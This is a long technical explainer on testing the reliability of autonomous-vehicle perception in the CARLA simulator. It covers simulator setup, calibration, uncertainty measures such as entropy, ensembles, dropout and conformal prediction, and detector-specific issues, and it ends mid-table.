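# Testing the Reliability of Self-Driving Perception in the CARLA Simulator

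## What is being tested, and what CARLA provides

A self-driving car's perception system turns data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the car's surroundings, such as a car 30 metres ahead and a stop sign on the right. Models trained on labelled examples do much of this work. A classifier assigns an input to a class, such as "stop sign", while a detector also locates each object in the image, usually with a rectangular box. These models make mistakes, so before a car relies on them to decide when to brake, its developers need to know how often they go wrong, in which conditions, and whether the errors could have been predicted from some number available at the time. Tests on real roads are slow and sometimes dangerous, so many research groups test in a simulator first. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that dates from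 2017, is a common choice.

### From camera frame to brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and its front camera captures a frame. In a modular driving system, separate components process that frame in sequence. The detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, a box and a confidence score, and the system discards those whose score is too low. A tracker links the remaining boxes to boxes from earlier frames that belong to the same object. It can then estimate how each object moves and keep following one that the detector misses for a frame or two. A localization component estimates where the car is. The planner uses all this to choose a manoeuvre, here stopping before the line, and a controller applies the brakes. At 20 frames per second, the sequence repeats every 0.05 seconds, in which time the car travels about 0.7 metres.

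An error early in this chain can affect the car's braking. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how perception errors usually affect driving. A false detection can cause phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an object that isn't there. A missed detection (a real object that the detector doesn't list) can leave the car with no reaction to a hazard. Localization errors make the car misjudge distances, and tracking errors, particularly at intersections, make it misjudge where other road users are heading. If the classifier labels a pedestrian as a stationary object, the planner may choose a manoeuvre that is safe around a post but not around a person. Because the consequences of these errors differ so much, a single accuracy figure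 is a poor guide to safety.

The paper that introduced the simulator, *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), includes a small working example of a modular pipeline. Its main network performed semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel of the image to one of five categories: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object or miscellaneous static object. The network learned from 2,500 labelled images, all from the simulator. A second network, trained on 500 images, estimated whether the car was at an intersection. A rule-based planner then switched between five states: following the road, turning left, turning right, crossing an intersection and stopping for a hazard. When the summed probability of an obstacle passed a preset threshold, the planner entered the hazard state and requested emergency braking from the controller. The planner had no metric map, so all its local planning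 depended on the layout that the perception networks supplied.

End-to-end driving models skip most of these intermediate steps. One network receives the sensor data and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their modular pipeline with two such models. One learned by imitating about 14 hours of human driving. The other learned by reinforcement, or trial and error with a numerical reward, over the equivalent of 12 days of driving. On the hardest task, routes through a town with cars and pedestrians, the modular pipeline completed 77% of runs in training conditions, the imitation model 83% and the reinforcement model 7%. In a town new to all three, the figures fell to 24%, 38% and 2%.

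The easiest task, driving straight along an empty street, gives a more informative comparison. In a new town with new weather, the imitation model completed 80% of runs and the modular pipeline only 50%. The researchers traced the pipeline's failures to perception. The pipeline worked when its network found the drivable road, but otherwise the planner and controller had no usable input and the run failed completely. These networks were small by present standards and the percentages don't apply to current cars, but the dependence on perception comes from the modular design itself.

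A modular design also lets a tester compare the detector's list of objects with the true list, frame by frame. An end-to-end model need not produce such a list, and unless its developers add one, "missed detection" has no clear meaning for it. Most methods for testing classifiers and detectors therefore assume a modular system.

### Confidence scores and the sources of uncertainty

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to a prediction. Many classifiers obtain it in two steps. The network first computes a raw score z for every class that it knows, and a function named softmax then converts the raw scores into values that add up to one:

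p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The results look like probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions scored 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten. Calibration is the agreement between scores and observed accuracy, and testers have to measure it on labelled data.

A classifier with only three classes, "bicycle rider", "pedestrian" and "car", might give an image of a person in a wheelchair raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 because of the large spoked wheels. Softmax turns these into a confidence of about 0.94 for "bicycle rider". This wrong answer gets a high score because softmax only measures how far one known class leads the others. It has no option for "none of these" and doesn't measure how different the image is from the training images. Many detectors score each class separately instead, which allows every score to be low, but an unfamiliar object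 can still produce a high raw score for some class. Training makes the problem worse because the usual procedure keeps rewarding higher scores for the labelled class even after the model classifies the image correctly.

*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), a post for the CARLA team, presented a new wheelchair model for the simulator's pedestrians as a way to keep perception models from classifying wheelchair users as bicycle riders.

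Someone must also choose the lowest score the system will accept. In the NIST study, Vassilev and colleagues set a detector's score for a stop sign to zero if it fell below 0.20. A lower threshold keeps more faint and distant signs, but also more false detections. They warn against treating their values as a universal benchmark, since a slow robot in a tidy warehouse can manage with a lower threshold than a fast-moving car.

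An uncertainty signal is any number computed at run time that should rise when a prediction is likely to be wrong. The simplest is one minus the confidence score. For the wheelchair, this would be 0.06, too low to raise concern. Uncertainty has two sources, and separating them helps explain why better signals are hard to design.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. When fog hides a stop sign, the camera has not recorded its outline, and further training cannot recover it. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) gives a dirty or wet lens as an example of a sensor problem, which has much the same effect. Getting closer, cleaning the lens or adding another sensor would help by improving the input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The image of the wheelchair user may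 be sharp, but the training data contained nobody like them. More examples would reduce this uncertainty.

In practice the two often occur together. When a detector trained only on clear-weather images is used in fog, the sign is hidden and the images are also unfamiliar. The results from 2017 show how much the training data matter. All three driving systems had learned in four weather conditions but in only one town. With traffic on the road, new weather barely changed the share of runs the imitation model completed (from 83% to 82%) and raised the modular pipeline's from 77% to 89%, while the new town cut both by more than half. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the drop to the second town's unfamiliar textures and 3D models, which is a gap in learning. These results don't establish that weather is harmless, because the two new conditions were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, and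 neither hides much from a camera.

Both sources of uncertainty are relevant to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as certain road types, a top speed, or daylight only. Developers can avoid the worst cases of hidden signs by excluding dense fog from the ODD, if the car can detect dense fog. They cannot exclude unfamiliar objects this way, because one may appear on a clear day on an ordinary street.

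### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model's outputs do not affect what happens next. A tester records a drive, runs a detector over the frames and compares its output with the ground truth. This takes few resources, and every detector receives exactly the same images, so a difference in results comes from the detectors. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its outputs, which changes the scene. If the car under test (the ego vehicle) misses a sign for half a second, it keeps its speed, the sign grows larger in the image, and the detector may or may not pick it up in time. An open-loop test cannot distinguish these outcomes, and it counts ten missed frames the same wherever they fall, unless the tester weights them by distance.

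The 2017 comparison ran in closed loop, so it could measure consequences such as collisions. The modular pipeline drove an average of 18.9 km between collisions with pedestrians in the training town and 1.4 km in the new town. These figures are closer to what matters on a road, but they mix the effects of perception, planning and control. To separate these effects in CARLA, a tester can run the same route again and give the planner the true state of the scene instead of the detector's output. Any collisions that still occur in the second run are not caused by the detector.

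### Why simulate at all

Some scenes are too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a child running into the road, an example given by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. A simulator can repeat such a scene many times, though exact repetition takes some care with settings and random seeds. The tester can also change only the fog while holding the street, traffic and approach speed constant, whereas real fog can't be scheduled and tends to come with damp roads and poor light. Simulators also provide labels, which people have to add to real recordings. *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (2021) notes that public driving datasets may lack the distance and speed of each individual object, which some safety measures require. A simulator can export both because it places every object itself. However, rendered images differ from real ones. Vassilev and colleagues, who drew most of their results from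 simulation, consider simulated data alone insufficient for high-risk settings and checked their findings against recordings from a test vehicle.

### How CARLA works

Five researchers at Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona built CARLA (short for "Car Learning to Act") because the alternatives did not suit urban driving research. Open-source racing simulators had no pedestrians, intersections or traffic rules. Commercial games such as *Grand Theft Auto V* looked realistic but gave researchers little control over the scene or the sensors. CARLA took its graphics and physics from Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, and added towns, vehicles and pedestrians that anyone could use for free. The first version had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 km of drivable road.

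The simulator has a server and one or more clients. The server computes the physics and renders the scene. A client is a program, typically in Python, that contains or connects to the driving system. It sends commands to the ego vehicle (steering from −1 to 1, throttle and brake from 0 to 1) and receives sensor readings. It also sends what Dosovitskiy and colleagues named meta-commands, which reset the simulation, change the weather or alter the set of sensors. A perception test is therefore an ordinary script that places the car, sets the fog, collects the images and passes them to the detector.

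The tests can be spoiled if the server and client are not properly synchronized. By default, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that in synchronous mode, the server waits for a "tick" from the client before computing the next step. CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* recommends always combining this mode with a fixed time step, such as 0.05 seconds, which gives 20 frames per simulated second.

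In CARLA's default mode, the simulation keeps running while the detector processes an image. If the detector needs 0.2 seconds per image, a car at 50 km/h moves nearly 3 metres in that time, and the number of frames the detector misses depends on the speed of the tester's computer. In synchronous mode, the simulation waits for the detector to finish. This makes comparisons cleaner but removes the detector's delay from the experiment, so a tester who cares about stopping distance has to add it back.

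#### Sensors

The first version offered an ordinary colour camera and two "pseudo-sensors", which output the true depth and the true class of every pixel. Later versions added radar, satellite positioning, inertial sensors and detectors for collisions and lane crossings. The simulated LiDAR rotates and, according to CARLA's *4th. Sensors and data*, returns a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity. A variant, the semantic LiDAR, labels each point with the class and identity of the object it hit.

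CARLA also models an event camera, or dynamic vision sensor, which CARLA's archived manual describes as measuring changes in brightness asynchronously. In a real event camera, each pixel independently emits an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set amount since its last event, so a running child produces a burst of events and a parked car almost none. A simulator renders complete frames instead, so it has to derive events from the difference between consecutive frames, and their timing is only as fine as the interval between frames.

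#### Weather

In 2017, testers chose from fixed combinations of two lighting conditions and nine kinds of weather. CARLA's current source code instead defines 14 separate numbers, including cloudiness, precipitation, standing water, wetness, wind, the density and distance of fog, and the height and direction of the sun. In the code of the older Unreal Engine 4 version, cloudiness, precipitation and standing water each run from 0 to 100. This makes it easy to vary one factor in even steps, but the scale has no physical unit. A precipitation of 60 has no stated equivalent in millimetres per hour, so an ODD written in physical units needs some translation. The default settings, a cloudless, dry day with the sun 75 degrees above the horizon, are about the easiest conditions available.

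#### Ground truth

CARLA exports ground truth, the true state of the scene, in several forms. The client can obtain the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. CARLA's *Bounding boxes* shows how to retrieve three-dimensional boxes for these and for fixed objects such as traffic lights and road signs. It also shows how to project the boxes into the camera image, where they can serve as the reference for a detector. CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) added an instance segmentation camera, which gives each pixel a class and a unique number for the object it belongs to.

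CARLA provides a bounding box for every pedestrian in the scene, including one who stands entirely behind a parked van. A tester who counts that pedestrian as a missed detection penalizes the detector for something the camera could not have recorded. Instance segmentation shows how many pixels of each object are visible, so the tester can set a minimum for an object to count. *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, which built its own version before the official one existed, also found that the method gave more precise distances to individual pedestrians than boxes did, especially in crowds.

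CARLA's labels can contain errors even though software generates them. The project's changelog, *LATEST Changes*, records that pedestrian boxes had been centred on the wrong point of the figure, so they did not line up with the visible body, and that the manual had listed 22 segmentation classes while the program used 29. A tester who relied on the old table could have scored correct predictions as errors. Drawing the boxes and classes over a few dozen images is a worthwhile check before relying on the labels for thousands.

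### Which version, and which engine

CARLA has two release lines. The older one has run on Unreal Engine 4.26 since version 0.9.12, released in August 2021 (CARLA, 2021). Its newest numbered release is 0.9.16, from September 2025. Besides the wheelchair, that release added a built-in connection to ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, and two tools from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NuRec reconstructs a scene from real sensor data and re-renders it with a changed viewpoint or trajectory. Cosmos Transfer1 restyles CARLA's output from a text prompt, for instance by changing the weather or buildings. The restyled images need checking before they are used in a perception test, because a generative model could alter a sign without changing its label.

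The newer line began in December 2024 with version 0.10.0, on Unreal Engine 5.5. It had better lighting and far more detailed geometry, but was nearly useless for testing in bad weather. According to *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), the weather was still fixed at daylight, with no control over clouds, rain, fog or the position of the sun, and Town 10 was the only one of the earlier towns that had been ported yet.

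By December 2026 that had changed. CARLA's manual now describes version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, includes weather, and can run complete driving systems, such as the open-source Autoware, in closed loop. The project's release list still ended at 0.9.16 in April 2026, so version 1.0 appears to be only months old. CARLA's *AWeather Class Reference*, in the code documentation, shows that the weather settings are now applied to the sun, fog and clouds. A comment there explains that without one function call, the sky would stay as saved in the map, whatever values the user's script set. A test in "dense fog" would then produce clear images without an error message, which is one more reason to check the images.

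Published research lags behind CARLA's releases. Grabowsky and colleagues used version 0.9.15, which dates from November 2023, and so did *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (February 2026). Results from Unreal Engine 4 versions may not carry over to version 1.0, because the detector receives differently rendered images of the same street. The version numbers are therefore worth checking before comparing two CARLA studies.

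## Choosing an uncertainty signal

A car has no ground truth while it drives, so an uncertainty signal has to come from the model's own outputs or from comparing them with those of another model or sensor. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates the method that produces the predictions, such as a single network or an ensemble, from the measure that turns those predictions into a number, such as entropy. The two are easy to confuse. "Ensemble uncertainty" is an incomplete description of a test because the same five models can yield several different numbers for one image, depending on the measure.

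### One network, one pass

Uncertainty can be measured as one minus the confidence score, which for a softmax classifier is the maximum softmax probability. This takes almost no extra computation, but the signal can stay low while the classifier fails, as with the wheelchair user. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and then rotated the test digits in five-degree steps, up to 90 degrees. The classifier's performance fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%.

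Temperature scaling can correct confidence scores that are too high or too low overall. The developer divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax, and picks the T that best fits a set of labelled images. With T = 2, the wheelchair user's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "bicycle rider" drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the prediction is still wrong. A sharp image of a real cyclist with the same raw scores would also get 0.74.

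Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a model calibrated this way can still be confidently wrong in new conditions. Scores can also become too low. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Taylor, Picón and Dhakal fitted a model that estimates the probability that a detector's box contains a real object. Its average calibration error was 0.11 percentage points on new images from BDD100K, the dashcam dataset it was trained on. On real fog images from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes with an estimate near 9% contained a real object.

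Predictive entropy uses the whole list of class probabilities:

H(p) = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K]

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ K bits when K classes share it equally. It can distinguish between cases with the same top score. A classifier that gives 0.5 to "stop sign" and 0.5 to "yield sign" has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives 0.5 to "stop sign" and 0.1 to each of five other classes has 2.16 bits. The calculation takes almost no time. With only one network, though, overconfident scores make entropy too low. For the wheelchair user, entropy is about 0.40 bits out of a possible 1.58.

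If a detector scores each class separately, a tester can treat each score as a distribution over two outcomes. For example, a stop-sign score of 0.9 becomes 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.1 for "not a stop sign".

### Repeated predictions

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network S times. Each pass drops different values, so the outputs vary. The average of the S outputs is the prediction, and their variation is the uncertainty signal.

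Vogt and colleagues showed that developers can add dropout to a finished network. They inserted it after every two-dimensional convolution layer of a trained segmentation model. Their signal counts how often each class wins:

u = 1 − exp(v_max) / [sum of exp(v_i) over all classes that won at least once]

Here v_i is the share of passes in which class i scored highest, and v_max is the largest of these shares. If all 20 passes label a pixel "road", u is 0. If 15 passes label it "road" and 5 label it "sidewalk", u is about 0.38. This measure ignores the size of the scores, so a top score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

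The main drawback of using multiple passes is speed. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) notes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of passes and often exceeds what real-time driving allows. Taylor and colleagues needed about 0.16 seconds per image to run a large detector once on a laptop GPU. Twenty passes at that speed would take 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 44 metres. This delay doesn't show up in CARLA's synchronous mode, because simulated time stops while the detector runs.

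Vogt and colleagues reduced the computation by running one pass on each of several consecutive frames and comparing the results. This "rolling" version assumes that the scene hardly changes across those frames. At 50 km/h and 20 frames per second, the car moves about 2.8 metres between the first and fifth frames, so some of the variation in the results comes from the motion. The car's speed and the frame rate therefore limit how many frames can be compared.

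Dropout also tends to understate uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the passes all come from one trained network and are too similar. The size of the signal depends on the dropout rate, so a threshold chosen at one rate does not carry over to another.

A deep ensemble replaces the repeated passes with M separately trained networks. The networks usually share an architecture and a training set, but they start from different random weights and are trained on the images in different orders. Ensembles commonly have five members, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. An ensemble needs M times the training, memory and computation of a single network, although its members can run in parallel on separate processors.

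Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, because separate training runs reach solutions that differ more than dropout passes do. They add that this advantage shrinks once developers calibrate the individual networks properly. An ensemble can still miss an error that all its members share. If the training data contained no wheelchair users, all five members of an ensemble might label one "bicycle rider" with a score of 0.94, and their disagreement would be zero. Designs that reduce computation by sharing most weights between members make shared errors more likely. The members of BatchEnsemble, one such design, behaved almost identically and were poor at flagging unfamiliar inputs.

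### Splitting total entropy

With several predictions for the same image, a tester can ask how much of the uncertainty is disagreement. Let p̄ be the average of the M members' probabilities. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] + MI

H(p̄) is the total predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, and MI is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, which measures how much the members disagree. Researchers usually interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and MI as epistemic uncertainty.

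Suppose two models estimate the probability that an object is a stop sign, and their outputs are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, because its output is close to 0 or 1. The remaining 0.53 bits measure the disagreement between the models. If both models output 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. An unfamiliar kind of sign could produce the first result, and a sign behind dense fog could produce the second. Total entropy alone can't distinguish these two cases.

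The equation is mathematically sound, but researchers dispute how to interpret its parts. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither part is a suitable measure of the uncertainty it is meant to represent. One problem is that mutual information responds only weakly to disagreement when each member is unsure. If two models output 0.6 and 0.4, they favour opposite answers, yet the mutual information is only 0.03 bits.

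*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists further objections from earlier research, including that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. One way to picture complete ignorance is a very large ensemble whose outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its mutual information is about 0.28 bits, roughly half that of the two models at 0.9 and 0.1.

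The same paper instead splits the variance for each class into a part within the models and a part between them, which measures their disagreement. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 within and 0.16 between. For 0.6 and 0.4, the parts are 0.24 and 0.01, so the between-model part is also small when both models are unsure.

The average member entropy also needs caution, because it is only the models' estimate of how ambiguous the input is. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which this estimate is right on average. Roughly, for any group of inputs that the model treats alike, the spread of its predicted probabilities must match the spread of the true ones. Ordinary driving datasets have one label per object, so they do not reveal the true probabilities. A more practical check in CARLA is to vary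 one cause at a time. If a tester thickens the fog and only the mutual information rises, the models are treating the fog as unfamiliar, even if in theory the signs it hides should count as ambiguous input.

### Evidential and random-set networks

Evidential networks are designed to separate ambiguity from ignorance in a single pass. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0. In the usual formulation, the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S, where S is the total evidence plus K. With three classes and nine units of evidence for each, every class has a probability of 1/3 and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence, the probabilities are the same but the uncertainty is 1, a difference that softmax outputs would not show.

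This works only if the network produces little evidence for unfamiliar inputs, which the basic design doesn't ensure. Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence on inputs far from the training data as a known weakness, along with sensitivity to the training setup. To reduce this overconfidence, developers can include unfamiliar examples in training, which helps to the extent that they resemble what the car later encounters. They can also add a model of how common each kind of input was in the training data.

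Random-set networks can assign probability to sets of classes as well as single classes. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three classes in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, and the labels from the wheelchair example fit their illustration well. Suppose the network assigns a mass of 0.5 to "bicycle rider", 0.1 to "car", and 0.4 to the set {bicycle rider, pedestrian}. The 0.4 means that the evidence points to one of these two classes but doesn't favour either.

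The belief in a set is the total mass of everything inside it, so the belief in {bicycle rider, pedestrian} is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides each set's mass equally among its members. This gives 0.7 for "bicycle rider", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "car", and the entropy of these values can serve as a signal. The masses also limit each probability. The probability of "bicycle rider" could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how much of the shared mass belongs to "pedestrian". The width of this range, 0.4, is a separate signal of epistemic uncertainty.

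N classes have 2^N possible sets, which is more than 10²⁴ for the 80 classes of a common detector. Manchingal and colleagues therefore keep the single classes and add a limited number of larger sets, choosing those whose classes overlap most in the features of the training images. A prediction takes one pass through the network, and developers need to retrain only the final layers. But the network has no output for a set outside this selection. If {bicycle rider, pedestrian} isn't included, the network has to assign the 0.4 to other sets. The method is also designed for classification, so adapting it to a detector takes extra work. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes running such a classifier on a real racing car.

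### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score measures how much an input differs from the training data, regardless of which class wins. The energy score uses the same raw scores as softmax:

E = −ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

For the wheelchair user's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, E is about −4.1. If a clear photograph of a cyclist produced raw scores of 14, 11 and 10, softmax would give the same 0.94 because the differences between the scores are the same, but E would be about −14.1. A higher E suggests a less familiar input, so energy can separate these two images. However, this depends on unfamiliar objects getting low raw scores, which isn't guaranteed.

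Other scores use the network's internal features. A tester can record the average features of each class in the training data and measure how far a new image's features lie from the nearest average, allowing for the normal spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). This takes one pass through the network and a little arithmetic. It works poorly if the network maps different inputs, such as a wheelchair user and a cyclist, to nearly the same features, so some methods change the training to keep them apart.

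These scores predict errors poorly on familiar but difficult images, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car. They can also rise because of harmless differences. For example, a detector trained on photographs might produce high scores on every CARLA frame because the images are rendered. Testers should therefore record the score on clear, easy CARLA scenes first and look for increases from that level.

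### Conformal prediction and the weather

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The size of the set is the uncertainty signal. The tester first collects n labelled images that were not used in training and computes a score for each that is high when the prediction is poor, such as one minus the probability of the true class. The tester then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q, where α is the acceptable error rate.

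With 999 images and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model outputs 0.55 for "stop sign", 0.30 for "yield sign" and 0.15 for "speed limit", the set contains the first two. The set for the wheelchair user, however, contains only "bicycle rider", so a prediction can be wrong even when its set is small.

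The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image could swap places without changing their joint probability. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the others, and it exceeds q at most 10% of the time. The guarantee needs no assumption about the classifier. If the tester calibrates in clear weather and then drives into fog, the new scores tend to be higher, more of them exceed q, and the guarantee no longer applies.

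*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested several conformal methods on artificially corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. With one smaller network and the simplest method, even the mildest level of every type of corruption pushed coverage below the 90% target.

Putting some fog into the calibration set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the guarantee covers only the average over all images. If 90% of the images are clear and have 95% coverage, foggy images can have 45% coverage and the average is still 90%.

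Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of weather on a detector, using conformal risk control. This variant limits an average loss, here the share of real objects in an image that the detector misses. It chooses the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share missed on the n calibration images. With 100 images and a limit of 20%, the threshold may miss at most 19.2% of the objects during calibration.

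On DAWN, which contains real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of the objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept misses just under 20% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, more than a planner could reasonably handle.

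Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. A CARLA script has access to the exact fog setting, so a test that uses that setting to choose the threshold gives the detector information that a real car might lack.

A 50-second simulated drive at 20 frames per second yields 1,000 images, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a tester splits them at random, near-duplicates end up in both the calibration and test sets, and coverage looks better than it would on a new drive. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other avoids this, but leaves the tester with far fewer independent examples than frames.

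### What changes when the model is a detector

Comparing ensemble members is simple for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Detectors return lists of boxes in different lengths and orders, so the tester has to decide which boxes refer to the same object before measuring disagreement. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

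*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a matching rule for four LiDAR detectors on two real driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The rule starts with the first ensemble member's boxes and adds the best-matching box from each other member if the IoU is at least 0.5. It keeps a detection only if at least three members contribute boxes. The paper notes that this vote rejects objects before any uncertainty threshold applies. A car that only two members find disappears from the results, even though the members clearly disagree about it. Under the rule as described, a car that only the first member misses also disappears.

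*Real-Time Evaluation of Perception Uncertainty and Validity Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2023), which also used KITTI, instead starts a new group whenever a box matches no existing group. Each network can add only one box to a group, so the number of networks that find an object is itself a signal.

The tester must also decide how to count ensemble members that don't report an object. Suppose three of five detectors give a sign a score of 0.8 and the other two don't report it. Averaging only the three reported scores gives 0.8, which hides the disagreement. Counting the missing scores as zero gives an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.39, but it makes the result sensitive to the minimum score for reporting an object. If that minimum is 0.20, two detectors that score an object 0.21 and 0.19 nearly agree, but the tester records 0.21 and 0.

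#### Uncertainty about location

A detector can be sure that an object is a car and still be unsure where it ends. One way to capture this is to train the detector to output a variance σ² for each edge of the box along with the position μ. If y is the true position, training minimizes

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term rewards a large variance where errors are large, and the second penalizes a large variance everywhere. The detector still needs only one pass. In an ensemble, the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their predicted positions. If two members place the left edge of a car at pixels 100 and 110, each with a variance of 16, the total variance is 16 + 25 = 41, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.4 pixels.

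*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) uses the learned variance to set the width of conformal intervals around each edge. Compared with fixed widths, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes on KITTI from 75% to 80%, but lowered the share of true boxes fully contained in the enlarged ones from 75% to 72%. In the worst case, the error rates of the four edges add up, so a 90% guarantee for the whole box requires 97.5% for each edge. These results used 90% per edge, which guarantees only 60% for the whole box.

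At long range, an error of a few pixels can change a distance estimate substantially. If a car estimates distance from the height of a sign in the image, and a 0.75-metre sign 50 metres away is 15 pixels tall, a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by more than 3 metres.

#### Objects without a box

A missed object has no box, and therefore no score, entropy or location variance. The average uncertainty of all reported detections can even fall when the detector misses a difficult object, which makes the frame look better. Guarantees can also leave out missed objects. The intervals of Ries and colleagues, for example, apply only to objects that the detector has found. Conformal risk control counts missed objects because it calibrates the confidence threshold itself, but it cannot meet every target. Taylor and colleagues found that 11–18% of objects had no matching box even when they kept every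 box with a score of at least 0.001, so no choice of threshold would recover those objects.

The car needs another source of information to notice that its detector has missed an object while driving. A second ensemble member or a second sensor may find the object. *Real-Time Evaluation of Perception Uncertainty* compares LiDAR detections with camera detections for this reason. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe checks for inconsistency, such as when a tracker still follows an object that the detector no longer reports. They caution that such checks work only if enough of the other outputs are correct.

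Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a separate network to raise an alarm when the detector misses a sign, using the detector's internal features. On a Belgian traffic sign dataset, the network caught 80% of the missed signs, and about 90% of its alarms were correct.

CARLA's ground truth shows where each missed object was. A tester who has saved the low-scoring boxes that the detector normally discards can check whether a missed sign had a box with a score of 0.19 or no box at all. Lowering the score threshold could recover the sign only in the first case.

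Segmentation models avoid the problem of absent boxes because they assign a class to every pixel. But Vogt and colleagues average the uncertainty over all pixels into one value per frame. A distant sign of 30 by 30 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 1280 by 720 image, so even complete uncertainty about it would barely change the average. A tester interested in signs should average over the sign's own pixels instead.

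### Disagreement between different architectures

Training five copies of one detector takes time, so testers may prefer to download five different detectors. Vassilev and colleagues did this in CARLA and used the standard deviation of the scores as a "heuristic surrogate" for the models' unknown uncertainties. But different architectures scale their scores differently.

Suppose detector A gives clear stop signs a score of 0.9 and detector B gives the same signs 0.6, and both are right 90% of the time. They agree about the signs, but the standard deviation of their scores is 0.15 and the mutual information is 0.09 bits. If fog then lowers A's scores to 0.6 and leaves B's unchanged, the standard deviation falls to zero, suggesting less uncertainty even though A has become less confident.

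Copies of one architecture are less prone to this because they usually score on similar scales. With different architectures, the tester can first calibrate each detector separately, so that 0.9 means the same for all of them. Labelled CARLA images from drives outside the test are suitable for this. Calibration in clear weather may not hold in fog, so it also helps to plot each detector's scores individually. Different architectures have the advantage that they may make different mistakes, but they can still share the same gaps if they all learned from the same images.

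### Matching signals to tests

The table assumes that the tester also records the plain confidence score, which costs nothing and shows whether a more expensive signal adds anything.

| Purpose of the test | Suitable signal | Cost at run time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a baseline | One minus the confidence score, or entropy | None to speak of | Confident errors on unfamiliar objects |
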